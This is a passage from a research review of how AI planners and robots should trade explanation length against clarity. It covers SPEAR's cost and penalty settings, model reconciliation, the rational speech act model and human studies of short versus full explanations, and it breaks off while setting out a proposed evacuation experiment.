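Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The figures somewhat support this for one-sided arguments, but full reasoning mostly increased acceptance of right answers. Overall accuracy was 60.4% both with full reasoning and with arguments for and against the answer. Those two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers the most, from 53% to 47%, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the six-point difference could be chance.

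An explanation can also make people rely on a model more even if it is no longer than the alternatives. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted students' results or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw one of three explanations of similar length, which were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy didn't improve. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

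These experiments concerned answers and predictions, not an agent's policy, but they suggest a problem with how Zhang and colleagues express doubt. The expert's example includes "it appears" and "may be", and a model that imitates it will hedge in the same way however reliable the tree is. When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A program could do something similar for a policy by counting how often the agent had taken the same action in states that reached the same branch of the tree. It could then use that count to choose "always", "usually" or "sometimes" for the model to include, which would add one word to the explanation.

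## What the cost should measure and how heavy the penalty should be

In SPEAR, the designer sets an explanation cost $c_j$ for each phrase, which helps determine whether an extra word is worth including, and a penalty L for each state on the escape route that a warning covers. Tabrez and colleagues say little about how to choose either number, beyond suggesting phrase length or speaking time as the cost and requiring L to be large. Costs can differ from task to task, and basing them on length, they write, "could" make explanations easier to understand.

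This is only a suggestion, as neither version of the SPEAR paper reports a test that varies the costs. The paper's study with 12 researchers compared phrases such as "the red cereal and purple cereal" with "cereals", but these differ in precision as well as length. A designer therefore has to decide what to count without evidence from SPEAR.

### Six prices for the same fire

This table gives the explanation cost of three warnings about the two fires in the office example, with L set to 10. The first warning uses two room phrases, "near Conference Room 3" and "beside the copy room". The second is "in the central hallway", which also covers six safe states. The third is "upstairs", which covers a landing on the escape route.

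| What the cost counts | Two room phrases | "In the central hallway" | "Upstairs", including L | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | 2 | 1 | 11 | hallway |
| Words | 8 | 4 | 11 | hallway |
| Characters, with spaces | 42 | 22 | 18 | upstairs |
| Seconds, at four syllables a second | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 | hallway |
| Words, but 10 for an unfamiliar hallway | 8 | 10 | 11 | rooms |
| States the listener now believes are burning | 2 | 8 | at least 19 | rooms |

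Giving every predicate the same cost is reasonable if each one is a separate thing for the listener to check. In SPEAR, however, $c_j$ is the cost of a whole phrase, which can join several predicates. If "upstairs and near the copy room" has the same cost as "upstairs", the penalty does not discourage the extra condition, so the designer has to include a cost for each condition in the phrase.

Words and characters are easy to count and roughly track reading time. In the table, counting characters selects the phrase that blocks the way out because L stayed at 10, even though a phrase has about five times as many characters as words. With L at 55, the cost of "upstairs" would be 63 characters, and the hallway would again have the lowest cost. The two measures can also disagree when no phrase touches the route. For example, "in the hot lab" has more words than "decontamination area" but fewer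 characters.

Speaking time is easier to justify as a cost measure in an emergency, because the fire keeps spreading while the message plays. A designer can measure it by running the phrases through a speech synthesiser. It is less suitable for a written manual, where a reader can skim or go back.

All these measures add up the cost of each phrase separately, but phrases in a sentence can share words. "Near Conference Room 3 or 4" is shorter than "near Conference Room 3" and "near Conference Room 4" written out separately, so the program assigns too high a cost to phrases like these.

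### Unfamiliar phrases

A visitor who came for a meeting in Conference Room 3 and used the copier may know both rooms but not which hallway is the "central" one. Raising the hallway's cost from 4 to 10 makes the program name the rooms instead.

The extra 6 can be interpreted as the average loss from misunderstanding the phrase. Suppose each word takes one point off the reward, and a visitor who misunderstands the warning walks through both fires, losing 100 points in each. If the chance of misunderstanding is 3%, the average loss is 6 points. If the chance is 20%, the average loss is 40 points, and the phrase should cost 44 once its words are counted.

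*An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*, a 2018 paper on how speakers choose their words, suggests a way to compute familiarity automatically. One of its options is to take the cost from a language model, so that common phrases get a low cost. But common phrases aren't always the ones a particular listener knows. A first-time visitor won't know which room "Conference Room 3" is, even though the words are ordinary. The staff may all know a certain room by a less common phrase, such as "the fishbowl".

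A high cost also doesn't stop the program from using a phrase. If Conference Room 3 is unfamiliar too and also costs 10, the room phrases total 14. The hallway phrase, at 10, again has the lowest cost, so the visitor hears it even though the program has marked it as unfamiliar. When someone certainly doesn't know a phrase, removing it from the program's list is better. SPEAR then has to find another phrase or report that it has none.

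### Counting the facts a listener must revise

A short sentence can require a large change in what someone believes. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) therefore measure an explanation by the number of facts it changes in the listener's model of the task. A robot's plan may be the best one under its own model but seem wasteful or impossible to someone with a different model. Model reconciliation corrects the person's model until the plan is the best one under that model too.

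One example is Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this would wonder why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to correct their understanding.

To find such corrections, the program writes each model as a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. It then looks for the updated list $\widehat{M}$ that solves

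$$\min_{\widehat{M}} \; |\widehat{M} \,\triangle\, M^H| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*(\widehat{M})$$

Here $M^H$ is the person's original list, and △ gives the facts that appear in only one of the two lists. $C(\pi^*, \widehat{M})$ is the cost of the robot's plan under the updated list, and $C^*(\widehat{M})$ is the cost of the best plan under that list. Each correction must also agree with the robot's own model.

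The savings depend on the task. In an experiment without human participants, Chakraborti and colleagues removed facts at random from the models of three standard planning problems. Two or three corrections were enough in a block-stacking task with ten differences between the models, and one or two were enough in a planetary rover task that also had ten. A delivery task with five differences required four or five corrections.

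Giving the shortest explanation now may mean having to give another later. Suppose the person learns that Fetch also has to lower its torso before moving, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan will then seem to lack a step. The program can prevent this by giving both facts at the start. In the block-stacking task, explanations that stay valid whatever else the person learns contained three to five corrections.

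The argument for counting facts is that a larger explanation is harder for people to work into their reasoning. This is plausible, but one fact may be much harder to accept than another. Chakraborti and colleagues give every correction the same weight and note that a designer could assign different costs without changing the algorithm. One reason to do so is that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020).

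The count also depends on how the designer divides up the world. A fire in the hallway changes eight facts if the map divides the hallway into eight states, but only one if it treats the hallway as a single place. With eight states, the two measures lead to opposite choices in the office. "In the central hallway" uses four fewer words than naming the rooms, but it changes eight beliefs instead of two. Strict model reconciliation wouldn't allow the hallway phrase, since six of those eight changes are false.

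### How speakers trade words for information

Cognitive scientists have a formal model of how people weigh the cost of an utterance against its value, called the rational speech act model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the probability that a speaker who knows the true state s will choose the utterance u:

$$P(u \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \,-\, C(u)]}$$

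$P_{L_0}(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener assigns to the true state s when taking the utterance u literally, and C(u) is the cost of u. The number α controls how reliably the speaker picks the best option, from choosing at random when α is zero to almost always picking the best when α is high.

Suppose a fire is equally likely to be in any of 20 upstairs cells, eight of which are in the central hallway, and it is actually in one of those eight. After hearing "upstairs", a literal listener gives the right cell a probability of 1/20, whose natural logarithm is −3.00. After "in the central hallway", the probability is 1/8 and the logarithm is −2.08. The longer phrase scores 0.92 higher but uses three more words. If the penalty is 0.1 per word and α is 1, the speaker chooses the hallway phrase 65% of the time. At 0.5 per word, this falls to 36%. The speaker is equally likely to choose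 either phrase when the penalty is about 0.31 per word.

The formula puts words and information on one scale. An extra cost of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, exactly cancels the benefit of doubling the listener's probability of the right answer. Scontras and colleagues connect the parts of the formula to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation: be truthful, be informative and be brief. (When they rewrite the formula to show this, they divide by the logarithm of the cost. The correct factor is $e^{-\alpha C(u)}$.)

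The theory doesn't determine what a word should cost, so someone has to supply a number. In *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020), that number is a constant multiplied by the length of the utterance. In *From partners to populations* (2021), it is a weight between 0 and 1 that balances informing the listener against keeping the utterance short.

Real speakers also use more words than a simple length penalty would predict. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, review evidence that people routinely say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would be enough. They argue that the extra word helps because words don't fit objects perfectly. Suppose a small blue pin is beside a big blue one and a big red one, and "small" fits the small pin to degree 0.8 and each big pin to degree 0.2. A listener who hears "small" picks the right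 pin with probability 0.8/1.2, or 67%. If "blue" fits blue pins to degree 0.99 and the red one to 0.01, "small blue" raises this to 80%.

The same could be true of robot explanations. A predicate such as "within reach" is exact for the program but vague for a person, so a logically redundant second phrase may prevent a mistake. A program that penalizes every word and does not allow for misunderstanding would always delete that phrase.

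SPEAR assumes that listeners take a message literally, but the rational speech act model also describes a listener who considers why the speaker chose those words. In the example with 20 cells, a literal listener who hears "upstairs" gives the hallway a 40% chance of containing the fire. A listener who assumes the speaker faces a penalty of 0.1 per word gives it only 19%, because a speaker who knew of a hallway fire would probably have said so. If the listener assumes a penalty of 0.5, the figure is 30%. When the hallway is on fire, a program that says "upstairs" just to save three words could therefore make people less worried about the hallway.

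In these models, C(u) mostly represents the speaker's effort, so a designer who applies the formula to a machine has to reinterpret C(u) as a cost to the listener. The way people talk to each other is therefore only indirect evidence for the right value.

### A cap, a weight or a strict priority

Once the designer has chosen a measure, the program can use it in three ways. A hard cap rejects any explanation above a certain length, as Hayes and Shah's limit on clauses does. A soft weight trades brevity against some other benefit at a fixed rate, as β does in the information bottleneck. A strict priority puts one goal first and uses length only to choose among explanations that achieve it equally well.

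A hard cap on length suits a physical limit. A sign with room for 20 characters can fit "upstairs" but not "in the central hallway", however useful each phrase would be. A hard cap suits human attention less well, because adding a fourth clause to an explanation that was fine with three seldom makes it useless.

L is a soft weight, but it works as a strict priority if it exceeds the total cost of all the phrases. No saving in length can then make up for one extra overlap with the route. In the office, the four phrases contain 13 words or 72 characters, so an L of 100 is large enough for either measure. An L of 10 is too small when the cost is counted in characters, which is why the program chose "upstairs".

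This rule sets L higher than necessary. The lowest-cost set of phrases never needs more phrases than there are listed states, so L only has to exceed the number of listed states times the cost of the highest-cost phrase. In the office example, that product is 8 words or 44 characters. With 10,000 four-word phrases and five listed states, the total-cost rule requires an L above 40,000, but any L above 20 would be enough.

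A needlessly large L can also make explanations longer than necessary, because optimisation software often stops when its answer is within a tiny percentage of the best possible one. If an overlap is unavoidable, the software may treat totals of 40,001 and 40,004 as equal and return four words where one would do. A designer can avoid this by solving the problem twice, first for the fewest overlaps and then for the lowest cost among the solutions with that number.

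SPEAR also uses L as the threshold above which it looks for another route. In the 2021 pseudocode from Tabrez and colleagues, L is also the size of the penalty SPEAR then puts on the blocked states. These uses have different requirements for the value of L.

Suppose the program has selected "upstairs" and needs a route that avoids the landing. The 12-step route over the landing normally earns 88. Replacing the usual −1 for stepping onto the landing with −L changes that to 89 − L. The ground-floor route earns 75, so the program switches to it only if L exceeds 14. With L at 10, the route over the landing still scores 79, so the program selects it again, finds the same overlap and repeats this forever. The same happens with L at 2, so a small L leads to a detour only if the designer sets the landing penalty separately.

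The rejection threshold can fail even when no phrase touches the route. If cost is counted in characters, "in the central hallway" costs 22, which exceeds an L of 10. The program would reject this harmless phrase, find no blocked state to penalise and start again with nothing changed. Using three separate numbers instead of one would be safer.

### An exchange rate between words and results

A strict priority can be too rigid, because it would accept a forty-word warning to spare the visitor a one-step detour. It also treats all overlaps alike, although blocking a landing that is easy to avoid does far less harm than blocking the only exit.

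The alternative is to decide how much reward a shorter explanation is worth. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a robot that accepts a worse plan to avoid a long explanation. Their program chooses the plan π and the explanation E that minimise

$$|E| + \alpha\,[C(\pi) - C^*]$$

|E| is the number of facts in the explanation, C(π) the cost of the plan to the robot, and C* the cost of its best plan. This α has nothing to do with the α for speakers. It is the number of facts that the robot will explain to save one unit of plan cost. At zero, the robot takes whichever plan needs the least explaining. When α is large enough, it always takes its best plan and gives the shortest explanation for it.

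In a test of the program, a robot searches a collapsed building, and its commander has an outdated map. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. The robot's best route uses passages that opened in the collapse, but the robot then has to report two clear passages and one blocked one. It can instead clear some rubble and follow a more familiar route, which takes more work but only requires it to report one blocked passage.

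Average figures from the study with people illustrate how α affects the robot's choice of plan. The robot's best plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one fact, and plans that matched the person's expectations cost 16 and needed none. If these were three options for a single task, the robot would do what the person expects for α below 0.13, compromise for α between 0.13 and 0.5, and follow its best plan above that. The averages come from different sets of maps, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

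With a large L, SPEAR recommends a longer route only when its phrases would block the better one, but Chakraborti and colleagues' robot will take a longer route just to shorten its explanation. This makes sense in one of their examples, a Mars rover with a poor radio link. They acknowledge that their formula counts only the robot's costs and leaves out the listener's effort.

The same approach can price the office warning. "Upstairs" saves three words compared with "in the central hallway", but the detour costs 13 points. If a word costs k points, the shorter warning is better only when

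$$k + 13 < 4k$$

that is, when a word costs more than about 4.3 points.

Speaking time can supply a value for k. At 150 words a minute, a word takes 0.4 seconds. If the agent loses one point for each half-second step, it loses 0.8 points for each word, and the hallway phrase wins easily. Baier and colleagues point out that an agent can treat explaining as one more action. If the agent's model includes speaking time, the reward function already penalizes each word, so no separate weight is needed. This works when delay is the main drawback of a long explanation, but it leaves out the effort of understanding a phrase, which may continue after the sentence ends.

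A program could then replace L with the loss that L is meant to prevent. SPEAR already simulates what the listener will do, so it could simulate the walk after each of a few promising warnings and add the lost reward to the cost of the words. Overlaps would then be penalized only for the reward lost to the detours they cause. This would be slower than the integer program, because the loss depends on the whole message and can't be added up phrase by phrase.

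### Learning the price from people

People's behaviour can also show how much they value an explanation. In the study by Chakraborti and colleagues, 27 people judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Leaving aside a large penalty for approving an impossible plan, an explanation was worth requesting if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 5/70, or about seven percentage points.

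Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map. They also seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked much more often than the other. With 27 people this split is only suggestive, but a single weight set for the average person might suit neither group. The designers set the weight, α, themselves in the study and propose learning it from each user's behaviour in future work.

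Degen and colleagues weight informativeness and cost separately, leave both weights as free parameters, and compare their model with people's choices in online games. Weights fitted this way can show how much speakers dislike extra words, but a designer of explanations needs to know how well listeners perform, which speakers' preferences may not reflect. Sanneman and colleagues' finding that each extra bit adds more than 30 points of reported workload is closer to what the designer needs, but it doesn't establish how much lost reward a workload point is worth.

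A designer could tune the penalty directly on performance by generating warnings at 0.5, 2 and 8 points per word, having people evacuate a simulated building after hearing them, and keeping the penalty that gives the highest average reward, with listening time included. The best penalty would depend on the building and the people tested. A penalty that works for visitors might be too low for staff, who already know the layout and lose more by waiting for the warning to end.

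Another option is to let the listener choose the length instead of setting a numerical penalty. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that turns a robot's plan into text with several named settings. One offers a general picture, a summary or a detailed narrative. Another has five levels, from no reasons to every causal link between actions. The summary combines three separate actions of picking up A, B and C into one sentence. These settings are easier to understand than a weight of 0.8 points per word, but they don't guarantee a short text, since the summary of a long plan can still be long.

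## Whether shorter descriptions help people understand and act

A length penalty is only worth having if people do better with shorter descriptions. Existing studies make this hard to establish because most researchers who compared descriptions of different lengths also changed something else, such as precision or the facts included. Different researchers also measured different outcomes, and people can't always use the text they like best.

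### What people prefer

Tabrez and colleagues put SPEAR's relaxed descriptions in front of 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics. The researchers worked through five tasks: crossing a coloured grid (twice), searching a burning building for victims (twice), and watching a robot clear a table. In each task they first chose an action while part of the situation was hidden. They then saw the best behaviour and ranked three messages by how well each would have led them to it. For the table, the messages warned of "bad rewards" in these terms:

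- **Numeric:** objects 1 and 5 are at certain coordinates.
- **Exact:** the red cereal and the purple cereal are in the trash can.
- **Relaxed:** cereals are in the trash can.

Participants ranked the messages on six qualities: usefulness, conciseness, comprehension, cognitive load, help with the decision, and interpretability. The table shows which message ranked significantly higher.

| Task | Relaxed or exact? | Exact or numeric? |
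|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | relaxed on all six (overall test of the three messages) | numeric on conciseness |
| Grid 2 | relaxed on all six | numeric on all six |
| Fire rescue 1 | relaxed on cognitive load and interpretability | exact on all but interpretability |
| Fire rescue 2 | relaxed on comprehension and interpretability | exact on all but comprehension |
| Clearing the table | relaxed on all six | exact on all six (no separate test reported) |

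Nine of the 12 said they would want relaxed descriptions for further tasks. The exact descriptions did well less consistently. On the grids, participants ranked them below plain coordinates. Tabrez and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the tasks, which seems right, since anyone can find a cell from its coordinates. In the burning building and at the table, where coordinates mean little to a person, participants ranked the exact descriptions above coordinates.

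The table doesn't show that participants preferred brevity itself, because the relaxed message differs from the exact one in three ways, and they could have liked any of them. In the cereal example, the relaxed message is five words shorter, uses a broader category, and may be less accurate, though it is just as accurate if the red and purple boxes are the only cereals on the table.

The order of events also favoured the relaxed messages. Participants had already seen the right answer when they ranked the messages, so they knew the vaguer wording would have done no harm. Someone who hears "cereals" before choosing doesn't know this, and may wonder whether the cereal bars count.

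The published tests probably also overstate how significant the differences are. Tabrez and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which assumes independent scores, but one person's three ranks depend on each other because only one message can come first. For 12 people ranking three messages without ties, the test statistic is about 1.46 times that of the Friedman test, which statisticians use for such rankings. The strongest results remain significant after correction, but two comparisons between relaxed and exact messages in the fire tasks had a p-value of 0.021, which would rise to about 0.056 if these are ordinary two-sided values.

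### Shorter sentences with the same meaning

Comparing logically equivalent sentences keeps precision constant. In *Is Shortest Always Best?*, Calò, Levy and colleagues (2023) took formulas from a collection that pairs logic with English and computed the shortest equivalents of each, which reduced the average length from 7.1 symbols to 5.5. Three rule-based programs then turned the original and shortened formulas into English.

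One of the original sentences repeats the condition "if f is large" for each of two possible shapes. From a shortened formula, one program wrote "If f is large, then f is a cube or f is a dodecahedron." Another wrote "f is not large, f is a cube or f is a dodecahedron." The second sentence means the same and is a word shorter, but most people would probably find it harder to follow because it doesn't use "if" to mark the condition.

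Calò and colleagues had 42 people each rate 48 sentences for comprehensibility and fluency from 1 to 7. Among the six combinations of program and formula, the best used shortened formulas and averaged 5.19 for comprehensibility. They conclude that shortening a formula often improves the sentence but may not be the best strategy overall.

The shortest formula doesn't always give the shortest sentence. Logicians can write "not p or not q" with a single connective, the symbol for "not both". English has no equally compact word for it, and a program that translates the symbol directly produces "It is not the case that p and q". Hayes and Shah's method has the same weakness in principle, because it minimises the expression before putting it into words.

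These ratings are weak evidence about understanding. The raters agreed with each other only modestly (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Their comprehensibility scores also tracked their fluency scores almost exactly, so they may have been judging how natural a sentence sounded. None of them had to use a sentence to answer a question or check a robot's behaviour.

### What people know and what they choose

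Tabrez and colleagues' second study, which compared descriptions with step-by-step plans, did ask people to use the messages. They recruited 39 people online for the same five tasks and excluded one who failed attention checks, which left 19 in each group. The descriptions were relaxed, such as a warning about the purple and orange cells. GPT-4 wrote the plans from step-by-step accounts by participants in the first study, and experts checked them. Everyone chose an action before and after the message.

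| Measure | Description | Plan | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with correct knowledge, out of 5 | 4.11 | 1.82 | below 0.0001 |
| Tasks with the right choice, out of 5 | 4.31 | 4.74 | 0.157 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 4.66 | 0.009 |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.56 | 2.73 | 0.076 |

The difference in knowledge is large, but part of it comes from the study's design. The description told people which states were bad, and the knowledge score measured whether they knew this. The plan didn't say which states were bad, so people who were given the plan could only guess from the route. The score shows that people took in what the description said, but not that descriptions are easier to learn from than plans.

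Tabrez and colleagues predicted that the two groups would choose equally well and treat the p-value of 0.157 as support, but a high p-value can't establish this. Assuming the published test statistic comes from the difference between the averages, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 tasks in favour of the description to 1.0 in favour of the plan. The groups may have chosen equally well, or the plan may have saved people from one mistake in every five tasks. A claim of equality would need a margin set in advance, such as a quarter of a task, and enough participants to show that the difference lies within it.

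The description group reported a workload 0.83 points higher, with a similar 95% interval of about −0.1 to 1.8. Tabrez and colleagues conclude that relaxed descriptions decrease cognitive load, but they base this on the rankings in the first study, where the alternatives were exact and numeric messages. Compared with a plan, the description seems, if anything, to have taken more effort.

People reported no more work with a plan than with a description, which is a problem for anyone who uses word count to measure effort. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the plans, but a plan that spells out every move across a grid will usually be longer than "There are bad rewards in the purple and orange cells." A listener can follow a plan one step at a time, but a listener who gets a description has to find a new route. SPEAR's explanation cost doesn't include that work.

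Extra knowledge is most useful when a plan fails. A visitor told only to "take the left stairs, then the second door" will probably get out, but won't know where the fire is. If the second door is locked, a visitor who also knew about the fire in the central hallway could look for another way around it. The study ended when participants made their choice, so it didn't measure how much the extra knowledge would have helped if the plan had then failed.

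One participant who received a plan reported following the directions closely and ignoring their own first choice. Another complained of not being told why the recommended decision was best. A participant who received descriptions said the information led to "more calculated decisions". These comments fit the higher trust score for descriptions, but they are too few to show how common each reaction was.

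### Which kinds of length cost time

A long explanation can have more rules, longer rules, or more ideas to keep track of. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments that varied these separately. Participants saw a list of rules describing what an imaginary alien liked to eat, for example that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables in rainy weather. They then predicted a suitable meal, checked a proposed one, or said whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. A parallel set of experiments replaced meals with medicines. The experiments used aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

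The rules are in disjunctive normal form, like many of the policy descriptions in this field. Predicting the alien's meal is also much like predicting a robot's next action. The table shows how many more seconds people who answered correctly took for each added element.

| Added element | Range tested | Seconds each, medicines | Seconds each, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the list | 2 to 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
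| Item in each rule's outcome | 2 to 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Intermediate concept | 1 to 5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Repetition of a relevant condition | 2 to 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Intermediate concepts had a significant effect in both domains, but repetition had no significant effect in either. For lines and items, the small p-values are in the table's medicines column, but in the paper's text the significant effect is for meals. The domains are also mismatched between the text and the table in several other places, so one of them probably has the labels swapped. Either way, adding a concept increased the time taken the most in both domains, followed by adding an item.

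An intermediate concept is a group of conditions that several rules share. For the robot arm, a designer could define "ready" as "the part is within reach and the gripper is empty", and then use "ready" in the rules. Lage and colleagues expected intermediate concepts to save time because they shorten each rule. But people took 13 seconds longer with medicines and 8 seconds longer with meals when the concept was defined separately than when the conditions were written out in each rule.

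This result seems to count against abstraction, which people liked in Tabrez and colleagues' ranking study. Familiarity may explain the difference. People already know what "cereals" are, but they have to look back at the definition of a new term such as "ready". Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result holds for familiar concepts, and they cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate predicates sometimes made people faster. A worker who hears "ready" every day would presumably stop needing the definition, but each participant used a given concept for only one question.

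A new concept took about as long as five or six extra lines. If these times carried over to robots, it would be a mistake to give every predicate the same explanation cost. A designer could set the cost at one unit for a clause and six for a coined term, which would push the program towards longer sentences made of ordinary words.

The comparison between concepts and lines isn't quite even, though, because Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that people had to use every concept to reach the answer but could skip many of the extra lines. Part of the six seconds therefore reflects an extra step of reasoning. That an extra line adds little time also depends on having the text on a screen, with the relevant conditions in colour. Someone listening to a robot can't skip to the clause that applies, so each extra clause would add at least the time it takes to say.

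None of the changes in length or concepts significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people who found a question hard spent longer on it. In pilot tests with time pressure, accuracy was much lower. In an evacuation, people who don't have that extra time might make mistakes instead.

The results also come from people who were already fairly comfortable with logic. Only 367 of 900 participants met the conditions for inclusion, mainly by answering all three questions in a practice set correctly. The conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, attributes the exclusions to tasks designed with experts in mind. The excluded people might have gained the most from a shorter list. Each combination of conditions also used only one hand-written rule list, with the words shuffled, so an unusually awkward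 list could have affected the estimates.

Features of a logical statement other than its length can also slow people down. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) compared the equivalent forms in which computer scientists rewrite logical statements. The subject matter, the size of the formula, and negated connectives (such as "it is not true that A or B") all affected how well people understood a statement. The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability were poor predictors of understanding.

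This gives some support to Hayes and Shah's preference for small expressions, since size did matter. It gives less support to choosing disjunctive normal form for its tidy logical shape. A program could also add a penalty for "not", which takes people longer to process, especially when it occurs twice in the same condition. With that penalty, the program would choose "the gripper is empty" over "the gripper is not full", even though the two phrases are nearly the same length.

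### When a fuller explanation helps

Some studies favour longer explanations. Lage and colleagues summarise one by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), which varied the soundness and completeness of explanations for a recommendation system. A sound explanation contains nothing but the truth, and a complete one contains the whole truth. In this qualitative study, completeness was important for people to form an accurate mental model of how the system worked.

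SPEAR's hallway warning is unsound because it implies fires in six safe states, and incomplete because it leaves out any fire that the visitor is unlikely to meet. This may not matter to the visitor, who only has to leave the building once. But a fire officer who needs to predict where the next alarm will sound needs a complete description, and Kulesza and colleagues' result suggests that a short warning would serve the officer poorly.

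The wider literature is just as divided. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which people found longer models harder to simulate accurately, and two other papers in which larger models could be easier to interpret. They don't know whether the conflict comes from different models, tasks, subjects or meanings of "interpretable". Different meanings seem a likely cause. Calculating an answer from a model gets harder as the model grows, but a person who wants to know why it gave that answer may need the parts that a smaller model leaves out.

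Lage and colleagues cite research on clinical decision support in which overly detailed explanations raised people's trust but led them to rely on the system too much, while short explanations or none had the opposite effects. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer text from language models made readers more confident but did not improve their judgment.

Including the right fact can matter more than being brief or complete. In Boggess and colleagues' study of 116 people, the filtered explanations did much better than the unfiltered ones, and they also included a fact about cooperation that the unfiltered ones lacked. Sanneman and colleagues' workload experiments come closer to separating the amount of information from its content, but they used coloured maps and charts, which a listener doesn't have.

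### Telling people where to direct their attention

In a more recent experiment, a very short message changed what people did, though it explained the robot's uncertainty and not its policy. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied people teaching a robot arm to carry a mug by guiding the arm by hand. If the mug passes close to a laptop in some demonstrations and far from it in others, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the mug upright to think about it.

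The program looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It then names the feature in a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to what they show about the named feature.

Twelve people taught a real robot under three conditions: with this explanation, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and with no guidance. In all three, they knew the task's four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed earlier set and measured how much this improved or worsened the robot's learned reward function.

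| Condition | Change in reward, on a normalised scale | Workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |

The improvement with the explanation was significant, but small on a scale from the worst recorded movement to the best. Workload and preference did not differ significantly, so only asking people which condition they liked would have missed the benefit. People who preferred to watch the robot said they could see what to fix. One person who preferred no guidance said knowing exactly what the robot was confused about made them think harder about how to correct it.

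Most of the gain seems to come from how the robot weights the demonstrations. Only the explanation condition gave the robot information about which feature the person had been asked to consider, so the robot applied the special weights only there. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weights, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward function slightly worse (−0.017).

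The explanation did, however, affect what people said they tried to emphasise. Each of the 12 participants did two tasks per condition, giving 24 reports for each. After hearing the explanation, people said in 23 of the 24 reports that they had emphasised the named feature, and in about half that they had emphasised nothing else. After watching the robot, people often misidentified the problem, and in nine of the 24 reports they said they had emphasised only other features.

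This attention left less for the other goals, and demonstrations given after an explanation varied more on the features that the robot hadn't named. That was acceptable for this robot because earlier demonstrations had already covered those features. A short message may also lead a listener who has no such backup to neglect whatever it leaves out. For example, a worker who hears "watch the gripper" may stop watching the conveyor belt.

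The experiment supports choosing a relevant predicate, but it doesn't test brevity. No condition had a longer explanation, such as one that listed all four features and how sure the robot was of each. The robot also always named the right feature. In real use, it would sometimes name the wrong one, and people would attend to it just as readily.

### An experiment that isolates length

No study described here changes only the program's length penalty. Such an experiment would need an objective that also rewards something that takes more words. If the only other requirement is to cover a fixed set of states, the program will choose the shortest wording at any penalty above zero. If the objective rewards precision, the longer text will also be more accurate, and the experiment will have the same flaw as Tabrez and colleagues' ranking study.

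It is better to weigh length against the risk of misunderstanding, because extra words can make a place easier to identify without changing which states the phrase covers. Suppose a pilot test measures how often first-time visitors mark the wrong area on a map after hearing each of these phrases. A misunderstanding adds a penalty of 100 points on average, and each word adds a penalty that the experimenter sets. The last three columns give each phrase's total penalty at three values of the per-word penalty.

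| Location in the fire warning | Words | Misunderstood by | 0.2 per word | 2 per word | 8 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the central hallway | 4 | 20% | 20.8 | 28 | 52 |
| in the central hallway, past reception | 6 | 8% | 9.2 | 20 | 56 |
| in the central hallway, past reception, between the lifts and the copy room | 13 | 5% | 7.6 | 31 | 109 |

The program chooses the 13-word phrase when the penalty is 0.2, the six-word phrase when it is 2, and the four-word phrase when it is 8. All three phrases cover the same eight states, so the warnings are equally true.

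The longer phrases also include information about where the hallway is. To separate the effect of that information from the effect of length, a fourth warning can add two uninformative words, as in "please note, in the central hallway". Comparing it with the four-word phrase shows the effect of length alone, while comparing it with "in the central hallway, past reception", which is equally long, shows the effect of the added information.

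Each participant would tour a simulated building, hear one of the four warnings and try to get out. The experimenter would record three results:
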